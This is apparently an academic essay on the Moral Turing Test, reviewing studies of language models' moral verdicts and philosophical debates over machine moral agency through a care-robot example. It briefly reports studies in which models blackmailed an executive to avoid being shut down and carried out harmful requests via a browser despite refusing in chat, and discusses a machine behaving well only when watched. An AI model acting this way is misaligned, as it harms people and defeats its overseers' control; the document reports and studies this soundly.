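When people disagree on a question, a model can match them only by varying its answers in roughly the same proportions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) put 687 clear-cut scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones to 28 models. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear cases and gave varying, uncertain answers in the ambiguous ones. Sauter and Schirmer drew their dilemmas from the ambiguous set, and by then most models had settled on obeying the rule. Most developers' newer models were more decided than their older ones, and so easier to predict on questions that divide people.

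In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with 51,776 verdicts from the people who replied, and asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. For the best models, from the GPT family, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was 28 points for Claude models and 22 points for a mixed panel of all the models.

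The models' verdicts were close to people's on dilemmas where people agreed with each other. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, which often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable". Part of this difference is due to chance, because each dilemma had only about 32 human verdicts, and two groups of that size from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. The rest is real. By the total variation argument, an ideal judge who saw only one verdict on such a dilemma would correctly tell a GPT model from a person about 67% of the time.

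People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. For example, a model asked about someone refusing a tablet will very often mention autonomy, while a carer might mention the daughter, the next shift or what happened last time.

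Telling the models to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did not make their answers match people's more closely. Giving them sets of values that people commonly mention on that kind of topic improved the match by 64.3%. So the models can produce a wider range of answers than they normally do, if someone first works out what the range should be. That would be harder in a test on topics nobody had surveyed.

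### Differences between cultures

People in different countries also disagree with one another. In the Moral Machine data, the preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in Europe and North America. Takemoto's distance doesn't capture these differences, because it compares each model with a single average that mainly reflects people in Western countries.

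Zhijing Jin and colleagues asked 19 models the Moral Machine's questions in more than 100 languages, and found that how closely the models matched people varied significantly by language. Karina Vida and colleagues also asked models these questions in different languages, and found that the same model's preferences changed with the language. Such changes would show that a model tracks culture only if, for example, its answers in Japanese differed from its answers in English in the same direction, and by about as much, as Japanese people's answers differ from English speakers'. Language is also a crude guide to culture, since people in Lagos and Dublin may both ask in English.

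The other comparisons provide little evidence about cultural differences. Cheung and colleagues' first sample was American, and the Reddit verdicts come from people who chose to comment on an English-language forum. A model that matched either group might still make different decisions from people in another culture, such as Japan's.

### Noticing that there is a moral question

In all these studies, somebody had already found the moral problem and written it down. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models, and found that 66 used test cases fixed in advance. Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 papers, and cases from real life in only 14. Nearly all the scenarios highlighted the morally relevant facts and left out the irrelevant details that would normally surround them. Snoswell and colleagues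 compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

They counted only one paper that made a model pick out the moral details from a raw stream of information. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging, and five used anything besides text. The papers therefore left moral sensitivity largely untested, although a care robot would need it before its other moral abilities could be useful.

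Kilov, Snoswell, Lazar and two colleagues tested noisier cases in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and lay people to list the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did best at finding the relevant features. Its score implies that raters would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

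For a second experiment, with another group of nearly 600 raters, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios with fewer loaded words and more irrelevant detail. Three models were now significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answer, down from 53% in the first experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash would win 45% and DeepSeek V3 46%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were about level with people. Once the relevant features had been identified, no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

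The drop is modest and comes from 12 scenarios, older models and a different set of raters. The human answers were also the best of several. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 did well on Zhu and Lazar's checklist task, although those cases were not designed to be noisy. But even the second experiment told the models to look for moral features, an instruction a robot doesn't get when it hears a slurred word during an ordinary refusal.

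### What models say and what agents do

A model's stated attitudes are a poor guide to how it will answer moral dilemmas. In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7 on a questionnaire about how far they value humans above other species, while 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6. These lower scores suggest that models would be more willing than people to save an animal, but many models in the Moral Machine tests spared humans over pets more consistently than people did. The two tests used different models, and a person can reject prejudice against animals and still save the human, so the results don't flatly contradict each other.

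The risk is greater when a model works as an agent, taking actions such as sending emails or using a web browser. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality far better than they behave, and cite two studies. One, by Shomik Jain and colleagues, found that models were inconsistent about when they recommended calling the police over home-surveillance videos. This is weak evidence about action, because the models only made recommendations. The other study, by Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues, is more relevant. It found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation were easily led to carry them out when they controlled a browser.

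*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) cites evidence on both sides of whether a model's stated moral choices predict its behaviour. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues found that the values a model favours in dilemmas can help predict risky behaviour. The contrary evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email at an invented company. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Some models made the threat after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical.

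That gap between judgment and action is striking, but the researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and the models are now several generations old. We can't tell from this result how often agents act against their stated views in ordinary work.

These experiments also had no human comparison group. People often fail to do what they say they would, and a machine could do the same and still pass the MTT, but only if it failed in similar situations and about as often. For example, it might promise to report a colleague's mistake and then keep quiet at the end of a long shift, as a person might. To test this, experimenters would have to ask people and agents what they would do, then give both the same job and see what they did.

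### Where the gap is largest

The clearest measured difference between people's verdicts and models' verdicts is in dilemmas that divide people. Russo and colleagues found a 34-point difference for GPT models. If people split evenly on a dilemma, a difference of that size means that a model gives one of the two answers 84% of the time. An ideal judge who saw verdicts on ten such dilemmas could tell whether a person or the model gave them about 88% of the time, if the answers were independent.

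Models also differ from people when they must choose between acting and doing nothing, and some of the newest still change their answer when the question changes form. Both problems could shrink without bringing models closer to people on questions where people disagree, since a perfectly consistent model can always take the same side. The difference between what models and people actually do could be larger than any of these, but experiments in which only the machines had to act cannot measure it.

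## Would passing the test show that a machine is a moral agent?

Passing the MTT could settle one of three questions about a machine without settling the others: whether it acts morally, whether it is responsible for what it does, and whether it has moral standing. Suppose the nursing home's care robot passes. The managers will want to know whether they can rely on it when a resident refuses a tablet. If it hides the tablet and the resident falls, they will want to know whether to blame the robot or somebody else. When a better model comes out, they may wonder whether scrapping the old robot would wrong it.

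*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reviews philosophers' definitions of "moral agent" and finds that the term can mean something that has moral obligations, is accountable to others, is open to praise and blame, or acts competently in moral matters. Writers often call a machine a moral agent without making clear which of these they mean. Someone can meet some of these definitions more fully than others. We expect a four-year-old not to hit people, for example, but we hold the child much less accountable than an adult.

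### Bohn's defence

In *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn (2024) defends the test as a "good sufficiency test" for whether a machine acts morally. A sufficient condition guarantees a result, while a necessary condition is one the result requires. Being a spaniel is sufficient for being a dog, but not necessary, because there are other dogs. If passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for acting morally, every machine that passes acts morally, and some that fail may too.

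This limited claim avoids several of the earlier objections. The robot that judges recognise because it never snaps at anyone and the gentle carer who can't discuss ethics both behave well but fail the test. Those cases would matter if passing were necessary, but the claim that passing is sufficient is undermined only if something that doesn't act morally can pass.

According to Antipov, Bohn takes acting morally to mean having enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. To get from there to a conclusion about machines, a defender of the test needs something like these steps:

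1. An agent acts morally if it has enough autonomy to choose actions that count as moral, and chooses them.
2. This is an ability that shows in behaviour, and an agent can have it without being conscious.
3. The people in the human comparison group have this ability and use it.
4. If judges can't tell a machine's moral behaviour from these people's, the machine has the ability and uses it too.
5. Therefore, a machine that passes acts morally.

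Bohn needs something like premise 2, because Bohn doubts that machines will be conscious. Bohn's *Skeptical about conscious machines* (University of Agder) compares artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet but doesn't become him. A critic of the MTT could use the same comparison to say that a machine that passes is only playing a moral agent. A defender can answer that actors really do some of the things their characters do. Under premise 2, moral choice is more like singing, which an actor can really do while playing a singer, than like murder, which an actor only pretends to commit.

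Premise 3 also limits what the conclusion can mean. A robot that matches the home's carers may have the same ability to choose as they do, but the managers can't conclude that it will choose well.

### Proudfoot's objection and Bohn's reply

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot answered Bohn the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. As Antipov summarises her objection, the MTT is vulnerable to false positives, since a machine could pass because its programmer was cunning or the judge was gullible. This challenges premise 4, because either explanation would account for the pass without the machine having any moral ability.

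The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of programmer's cunning, in which a machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation, each written in advance as Block's Aunt Bertha would have put it. The machine would discuss tablets and yoghurt exactly as she would, although the programmers had done all the thinking. Nobody could build it, because if a judge can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of ten turns can go 10³⁰ ways. But a programmer with far fewer stored replies could still do well in a short test with predictable questions. Cunning is therefore a good reason to doubt a pass on a few familiar dilemmas, but a weaker reason to doubt a pass in long conversations where judges vary the case and ask follow-up questions.

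Gullible judges are harder to rule out, because people readily see human qualities in machines. In earlier work, Proudfoot argued that Turing's game discourages this, since a judge who humanises the machine will be worse at picking it out. Any version of the MTT in which judges look for the machine discourages it in the same way. The comparative MTT lacks this protection, because its judges only say which agent is less moral and have no reason to resist a machine's warm tone.

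Proudfoot also has an unusual reading of Turing, which may explain why the original test could work when the moral one doesn't. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. Being funny is a simpler example. If ordinary audiences in ordinary conditions laugh at a joke, there is no further question of whether it is really funny. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* rejects the two usual readings of Turing, that thinking is a kind of behaviour or that behaviour is evidence of thinking, as inconsistent with what he wrote in 1948 and said in 1952. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, disputes Proudfoot's reading.

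It is harder to treat morality this way. Even if a panel of judges sees nothing wrong with hiding the tablet, the robot has still deceived the man. Some philosophers think that right and wrong depend on how people respond, but they usually mean well-informed people thinking carefully, which is more than the MTT requires of its judges.

Bohn's three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025) answers Proudfoot. Antipov reports Bohn's point that the test is for artificial morality, not natural morality, and explains artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code. This changes the conclusion in step 5 more than it supports premise 4. If the test is meant only to detect artificial morality, a programmer's cunning matters less, because all artificial morality comes from programmers, but a gullible judge is as much of a problem as before.

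The reply also depends on what "artificial" means. If artificial morality is real morality, as artificial light is real light, Bohn has kept the original claim, and Proudfoot can ask again how the test rules out imitations. If it isn't real morality, as an artificial flower isn't a real flower, Bohn has given up the claim. Antipov's explanation fits MedEthEx, which has an explicit rule, much better than it fits a language model, which learned most of its moral behaviour from text that nobody had turned into code.

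### Good actions and good agents

Aristotle would have rejected premise 1. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, an action is just if it is what a just person would do, but the person who does it is just only if they know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character. Aristotle compares this to the way somebody can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because another person told them what to write, without knowing grammar. A robot that accepts the man's refusal may likewise have done the right thing without being good. A language model that answers as a saint or as a cynic, depending on its instructions, doesn't seem to have a settled character.

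Kant drew a related distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in line with it. His example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in line with duty, but the action has no moral worth, because he would cheat people if that were more profitable. A judge who saw only the prices could not tell him from a shopkeeper who charged fair prices out of duty.

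Not all Kantians conclude that machines are useless in ethics. The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes the work of the philosopher Sanwoolu, who thinks language models have something that functions as practical judgment. It lets them form maxims, or personal rules of action, that take account of the morally important facts. Sanwoolu concludes that developers could get a model to behave as Kant's ethics requires, but that the model would still be imitating a moral agent.

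Theories of moral agency differ on what a machine would be missing. Groff and Symons (2023), who focus on Aristotle, point out that for John Stuart Mill a moral agent must be able to calculate pleasures, and perhaps feel them. For David Hume it must reliably have certain feelings, and for existentialists it must have free will. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the MTT partly to avoid disagreement over which actions are right. But philosophers disagree just as much about what makes something a moral agent, and the MTT can't avoid that disagreement, because a Humean and a Kantian who accept the same result will draw different conclusions from it.

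Deborah Johnson made a more general version of the objection in 2006. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) summarises her as saying that a moral agent needs its own desires and beliefs, which together give it a reason to act. Johnson holds that machines have neither, and that no behaviour, however human it looks, can therefore give them moral qualities.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a machine could behave perfectly without understanding anything. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book in English while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He uses the book to look up which Chinese symbols to send back, and the replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no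 Chinese. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

In a moral version of the thought experiment, the questions are about a man who refuses his tablets. The replies mention dignity, consent and the man's dizziness, but the person in the room doesn't know that the questions or replies are about a man.

In a passage that Gudmunsen (2023) quotes in *Artificial Moral Agency*, Searle says that people are thinking machines and that a machine built with something sufficiently like our nervous system could presumably think too. But he denies that a program alone could think, because its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for arranging them but they aren't about anything.

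Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, book and room. Searle answered that a person could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* (2016) gives two other replies. One is that the argument assumes a program made of fixed rules, whereas newer systems learn. This doesn't help much, because a learned system also runs as arithmetic, which Searle could do by hand given enough time. The other is that nobody knows what consciousness is even in people, so it might be the kind of competence that such a machine has. That is possible, so the room can't prove that a machine lacks understanding. But a defender of the MTT needs a reason to think that a machine that passes has the abilities in premise 1.

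Semler argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that none of these abilities requires consciousness. In one of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. She uses this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. If beliefs can guide what someone does without any feeling, a machine without feelings might have beliefs.

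For Semler, having these abilities takes more than using moral words correctly in a few sentences. Someone with moral concepts should be able to recombine them freely, just as someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. They should also be able to tell moral rules from conventions, such as what to wear to a funeral. Judges could test for both abilities, though most experiments haven't asked them to.

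### Judging people by their behaviour

Turing answered a version of the inner-states objection in 1950. A critic had said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid arguing endlessly about this by following a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing proposed extending a similar courtesy to machines.

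Gudmunsen discusses the moral version as the Epistemic Challenge. According to this argument, people are competent at deciding who is a moral agent without knowing whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that people do know that other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Murder, for example, requires intent even though jurors can't see into a defendant's mind.

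Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, since people don't know which of those are conscious. This deals with the first objection better than the second. It also weakens the argument's starting point, because people have far less practice at deciding which non-humans are moral agents, and it isn't clear that they are competent at it.

In *The Turing triage test*, Sparrow rejects the comparison with other people. When somebody burns a hand, we wince without first inferring from their behaviour that they are in pain. Sparrow, following Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, thinks that this reaction comes before any belief about other minds. To show why machines are different, Sparrow imagines one that looks like a filing cabinet covered in lights. Its engineer explains which patterns mean that it is in pain and which mean that it is happy, and people treat it accordingly.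 Then the engineer comes back and says that the explanation came from the wrong manual and the patterns mean something else. People can now ask how they know that the new manual is right, or whether the machine feels anything at all, and no further study of its behaviour or structure will tell them.

Sparrow's example shows that we have evidence about other people besides their behaviour. They have bodies like ours and the same evolutionary history, so if I feel pain when I burn my hand, I have reason to think that you do when you burn yours.

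Training makes this difference more important. Suppose a manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot cares about the residents. Suppose also that a caring robot would comfort a grieving widow 90% of the time, and an uncaring one only 1% of the time. Seeing the robot comfort her should then raise the manager's estimate to about 91%. But if the developers had trained the robot to comfort people, so that even an uncaring one would do it 80% of the time, the same act should raise the estimate only to about 11%. Parents train children to comfort people too, but our shared biology gives us further evidence that children care.

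This problem affects claims about what a machine can do much less than claims about what it feels. Developers train chess programs to win, and nobody thinks the programs therefore only seem to win. If a robot notices which facts matter in many unfamiliar cases and chooses accordingly, it has that ability, however it got it. Training is a reason for doubt only if it may have produced the behaviour in the test but not elsewhere, as with the models that refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out when they controlled a browser. Organisers can check for this with more varied tests, but those tests won't show whether the robot regrets anything, because it learned what regret sounds like from people's writing.

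Nautilus' *This test for machine consciousness has an audience problem* discusses a test proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider that tries to remove this source of doubt. The testers keep the machine from learning how people talk about consciousness and then see whether it comes up with such ideas by itself. It would be very hard to do the same for morality with a language model, because removing everything about blame, promises or kindness from its training text would leave very little.

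The comparison with other people gives premises 2 and 4 some support if acting morally is an ability, but much less if Aristotle or Kant is right that the reason for an action, or the character behind it, matters as much as the choice. Behaviour is also some evidence of reasons. If the robot accepts refusals even when inspectors would prefer it not to, it is probably not doing so to please them. But Kant's shopkeeper could pass many such checks before anyone found a case where he would profit from cheating.

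### Whether "moral" would change its meaning

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, suggests that the meaning of "thinking" has shifted to make this possible, and that people now regard it as a kind of computation, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. Beavers will call a phone smart, but not thoughtful or wise.

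Beavers raises this in connection with the MTT, worrying that the meaning of "moral" could change in the same way. Most people today would say that something is morally wrong with a carer who follows every rule but feels nothing when a resident dies, or who does serious harm and feels no guilt. If passing a behavioural test were enough to be moral, neither people nor machines would need guilt, conscience or concern to qualify.

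Widening the meaning of "moral" to include machines could do harm in a way that widening "fly" to include aeroplanes did not, because people use "moral" to decide whom to trust, forgive and blame. A carer's guilt is relevant to all three, since it makes the carer less likely to repeat a mistake. This worry applies less to Bohn's narrow claim than to the original proposal, because one can say that a robot acts morally and add that there is more to being a moral person.

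*Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside whether machines can be moral agents and asks instead whether a system reliably behaves roughly as a human moral agent would. The system has to respond to morally relevant facts, remain open to revision and give explanations that satisfy the people affected. But the paper also asks whether passing an MTT and giving well-grounded reasons afterwards might be enough for "moral justification in practice". If managers came to accept that it was enough out of habit, Beavers's worry would have come true in at least one profession.

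### Being responsible

Even if a machine chooses well, it may not be fair to blame it for what it does. Gudmunsen uses the standard definition of responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for an action if it was aware of the relevant consequences and in control of what it did. Gudmunsen thinks a machine could in principle respond well to moral reasons, but that designed machines are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible. Many such machines also rely on moral deference, taking someone else's word for what is right.

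Suppose a carer and the robot both hide a tablet, and judges can't tell the two accounts apart. The managers can ask the carer for an explanation, discipline her if it isn't good enough, and expect her to feel responsible. If the robot hid the tablet because its developers rewarded answers that got residents to take their medicine, blaming the robot would excuse the developers. The MTT deliberately hides where each decision came from, which is what the managers need to know to decide whom to blame.

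Design can't be the whole explanation, since parents and teachers shape children without their consent, and we still hold the adults they become responsible. Gudmunsen accepts that some kinds of design might leave a machine autonomous, and thinks the most promising approach is to let artificial agents evolve instead of designing their values. Current language models are far from that, since their developers choose which answers to reward.

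Gudmunsen's point about designed machines also matters for Semler's argument. Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. If Gudmunsen is right, an unconscious moral agent is possible, but a robot that passes the MTT may not be one.

### Having moral standing

Passing the MTT is almost no evidence that a machine has moral standing, which concerns what others owe to it. A newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia would fail any version of the test, but it would still be wrong for a carer to neglect either of them. Sparrow's Turing Triage Test concerns only moral standing. A machine passes it only if a doctor could sometimes reasonably save the machine and let a patient die.

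Sparrow first supposes, as many philosophers do, that a person is anything with enough reasoning ability, self-awareness and plans for its future. Machines could one day have more of all three than any human. They would then pass, and before long the doctor would always be obliged to save the machine. Sparrow finds this so implausible that he counts it against the definition.

Sparrow proposes that persons are beings toward whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. A doctor who lets a patient die may see that patient's face in dreams for years, even if the choice was right. Sparrow thinks nobody could seriously feel such remorse about a machine, because machines lack the expressive faces and living bodies that these emotions respond to. Sparrow also thinks a humanlike android wouldn't solve the problem, because people would know that somebody had designed it and could always doubt what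 its expressions meant.

The argument depends heavily on what people can take seriously, and that has changed since 2004. Sparrow wrote that anyone who sincerely believed that machines had feelings worth moral concern would be misusing the language. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most experts thought he was mistaken, but they understood the claim and argued about the evidence. Whether the doctor would wrong the machine also seems to depend more on whether it can suffer than on whether people can grieve for it.

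Behaviour is a disputed guide to suffering too. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics contrasts ethical behaviourism, which bases moral status on behaviour, with a view derived from Searle. Searle holds that biological processes in the brain cause consciousness, much as other organs carry out digestion. A computer running a program would then have no moral status, whatever it did. Bohn's doubts about machine consciousness suggest a similar conclusion, because Bohn thinks much of the value of humans and animals lies in their being conscious. Someone who accepts both those doubts and Bohn's defence of the MTT could trust the robot with the evening medicines for years and then see nothing wrong with scrapping it.

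## Should imitation of human decisions be the goal at all?

Even if Bohn is right that any machine that passes the MTT acts morally, designers would still have to decide whether to aim for a pass, because a machine built to resemble people may be worse than one built to some other standard. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that imitation is the wrong aim because it encourages deception, lets poor reasoning go unnoticed and holds capable machines back. They would replace the test with verification, which means checking from a system's design how it will decide and why.

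### Deception and pretence

Arnold and Scheutz object that the test rewards deception. Banning the question "Are you a machine?" wouldn't help, because the machine would still have to keep the judge believing something false for the whole conversation. A designer who wants the machine to pass therefore has a reason to make it good at deceiving people.

One reply is that the judge has agreed to a game and knows that one of the respondents is a machine, so a false answer in the game needn't count against the machine's honesty outside it. Poker players bluff and actors pretend without wronging anyone, because everyone knows the rules. But the residents of the nursing home haven't agreed to any game. If developers build several versions of the care robot and keep the one that passes most often, they will tend to keep the one that is best at misleading people, and then use it to care for the residents.

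Organisers can avoid rewarding this skill by disguising only the wording of the machine's answers, as Garcia and colleagues did, or by showing judges descriptions of actions, so the machine never talks to a judge. The objection is therefore strong against the conversation version but much weaker against the others.

Turing's game also involves pretence, but Arnold and Scheutz think it matters less there. To keep up a pretence of thinking during hours of varied questions, a machine has to solve problems, follow the conversation and remember what it said earlier, and doing all that is close to thinking. Pretending to be moral doesn't become being moral in the same way. A carer who is after a resident's money might be patient and kind to her for years, until she changes her will, and the longer anyone watched him before then, the more they would trust him.

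A defender of the MTT can reply that this carer has considerable moral skill. To keep up the act, he has to notice when the resident is lonely and know when to leave her alone. A long pretence is therefore good evidence that someone knows how to treat people well, even if it is weak evidence of their motives. If he never stopped pretending, the resident would also get the same care as from a sincere carer.

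The managers would need to know that the robot won't stop behaving well, though, and they can't learn that from a longer test. The dishonest carer changes his behaviour when he has something to gain and thinks nobody is checking, but during a test somebody is always checking. If the robot behaved well only when observed, watching it for ten thousand evenings would reveal no more about this than watching it for ten. Arnold and Scheutz are right that length helps Turing's test more than it helps the moral one.

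### Reasons that don't match actions

Allen, Varner and Zinser had already noticed that a machine could explain itself well and still act badly. Arnold and Scheutz add that judges who compare actions instead can't see the reasons behind them. Suppose two robots each accept the man's refusal of his tablet, one because he understands what he is refusing and the other because its battery is low and it needs to recharge. The descriptions of their actions are identical, and judges would approve of both. The next evening, with a full battery, the second robot might keep pressing him until he gives in.

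Testers can often detect such a difference without looking inside the machine. They can ask the robot for its reason, then stage the same refusal when the man is confused, when the robot's battery is full, or when the man's daughter is in the room. If the decision changes with the man's understanding and never with the battery level, the stated reason is credible. People check one another's sincerity in much the same way.

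This is a good reply, but each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations to stage. Testers can also only vary the facts they think of, and few would think of the battery. Somebody who could read the second robot's decision rule would find the battery there immediately.

### Machines that could do better

Under the comparative MTT, a machine doesn't fail for behaving better than people. Arnold and Scheutz object that human conduct is still the measure, so a machine can pass while doing far less than it is capable of. A carer on the night shift can be in only one room at a time, but a robot connected to sensors in 40 bedrooms could know within seconds that somebody had fallen. If the robot attended to one resident and ignored the alarms from the other rooms, a description of what it did in that one room would look as good as a carer's, even though it was neglecting 39 people it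 could have helped.

The nursing home could answer this by treating the comparative test as a minimum. It would require the robot to be no worse than the home's human carers and set separate targets for the things that only a robot can do. This is sensible, but adopting it means accepting part of Arnold and Scheutz's argument, because somebody has to work out those targets without a human example to copy.

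Gerdes and Øhrstrøm are more sympathetic to the MTT, but they want more than imitation. A machine that passed for human could be as fallible as a human, and they think people will reasonably expect robots to be more reliable and less easily distracted. They would use the comparative test to assess risk, aiming to build machines that outperform people in every domain where the machines work.

### Different norms for people and robots

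Even an exemplary person might be the wrong model for a machine if the two ought to act differently. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz, Arnold and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a train carrying four miners to their deaths. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one miner.

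People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was allowed to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. A robot that learned from people how to avoid blame would therefore learn to do nothing, which people blame robots for.

This result also creates a problem for the comparative MTT, whose judges don't know whether a human or a machine acted. If people apply different norms to robots and humans, judges need that information. For example, a judge who reads that "the agent left the switch alone" might condemn the agent if it was a robot but not if it was a human.

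Later experiments support the difference but show that it varies with the robot's appearance and the structure of the dilemma. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found in three further studies that people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. Judgments of the more humanlike robots were closer to judgments of humans. In a version of the dilemma where the agent used one person's death as the means of saving four others, people considered the sacrifice worse than inaction for both the human and the robot.

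Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, used a military dilemma in which a human pilot or a machine decides whether to launch a lethal strike. People again blamed the human and the machines differently. The researchers think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command. A pilot who launches the strike can point to superiors who approved it, but people may not accept the same justification for a machine.

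People sometimes judge a robot more favourably for saving fewer lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result.

Many people would prefer the machine not to decide at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. If care-home residents feel the same way, they may want the robot to fetch a nurse when someone refuses a tablet, so that she can use her own judgement. In a Moral Turing Test, a robot that kept fetching the nurse would be easy to distinguish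 from a person, even if it was doing what residents wanted.

These experiments measure what people expect of machines, and those expectations can be wrong. If four deaths are worse than one, they are worse whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Most of the studies also predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed as people have become used to asking machines for advice.

The right action may differ for a robot and a person, and there are better reasons to think so than public opinion. If one carer in ten hides tablets, her residents are affected and her colleagues can talk to her about it. If a manufacturer installs the same habit in ten thousand robots, it sets a policy for ten thousand wards. A carer might also hesitate at the railway switch because she would have to live with having killed somebody. Although that is a good reason to forgive her, it doesn't justify building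 the same hesitation into a robot.

### A rescue that people reject

Arnold and Scheutz worry that imitation will keep machines from doing better than people. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use the rescue in *I, Robot* to raise the opposite worry, that a machine that calculates better than people may do something people are right to reject. They imagine a robot that passes the comparative MTT by outperforming humans and ask whether people would have to give up too much to live with it.

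The robot saved Detective Spooner because it estimated his chance of survival at 45% and the girl's at only 11%. A consequentialist can easily defend this choice. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm point out that a deontologist can defend it too, using the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes side effects from means, as in the runaway train case. The robot did not use the girl's death as a means to save Spooner. The choice is therefore defensible under two rival theories, but Spooner is still certain that a person would have tried to save the girl.

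Giving children extra weight would have changed the decision only if the robot counted the girl's life as worth more than four times Spooner's (45 ÷ 11 is about 4.1). Counting years of life wouldn't have changed it either. If he had 45 years left and she had 70, the robot could expect to save about 20 years by choosing him and about 8 by choosing her. Spooner seems to think that an adult owes it to a child to try, and that an 11% chance is good enough.

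Spooner isn't obviously right. If you knew you would be one of the two people in the river, but not which one, you would have a 22.5% chance of surviving under the robot's rule and a 5.5% chance under Spooner's. Many people might still prefer Spooner's rule, because they want to live among people who try to save children first. The scene shows that people can reject a choice supported by good arguments, but Gerdes and Øhrstrøm need more than this scene to show that people would be right to reject it.

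A judge in the MTT could identify this robot if most people would have tried to save the girl. Requiring imitation therefore helps to screen out machines whose choices would appal people, but it equally screens out machines whose choices are better than ours.

Later in the film, the robots conclude that they can protect humanity only by taking control of it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use this to argue that trust between people and robots would disappear if robots overrode human freedom, including the freedom to make mistakes. They suggest building machines that learn from experience whom and what to trust. A robot that learned from everyone on the ward would also learn from the carer who wanted to benefit from the will, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm admit that the crucial problem is how a machine would work out which people deserve trust.

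### How verification would work

Arnold and Scheutz's alternative is to design a system for transparency, so that it explicitly represents how it bases its decisions on norms. An inspector can then follow a decision all the way from what the machine perceives to what it physically does. For the care robot and the refused tablet, the steps might look like this:

1. **Perception.** The robot turns sound and video into statements such as "the resident refused" and "the resident seems confused". Engineers measure how often it gets each one right, including in a noisy room, and decide what it should do when it is unsure.
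2. **Norms.** Designers write the norms in a form that the program uses directly, such as "never give medicine without the resident's knowledge". Residents, relatives and nurses can read them and object.
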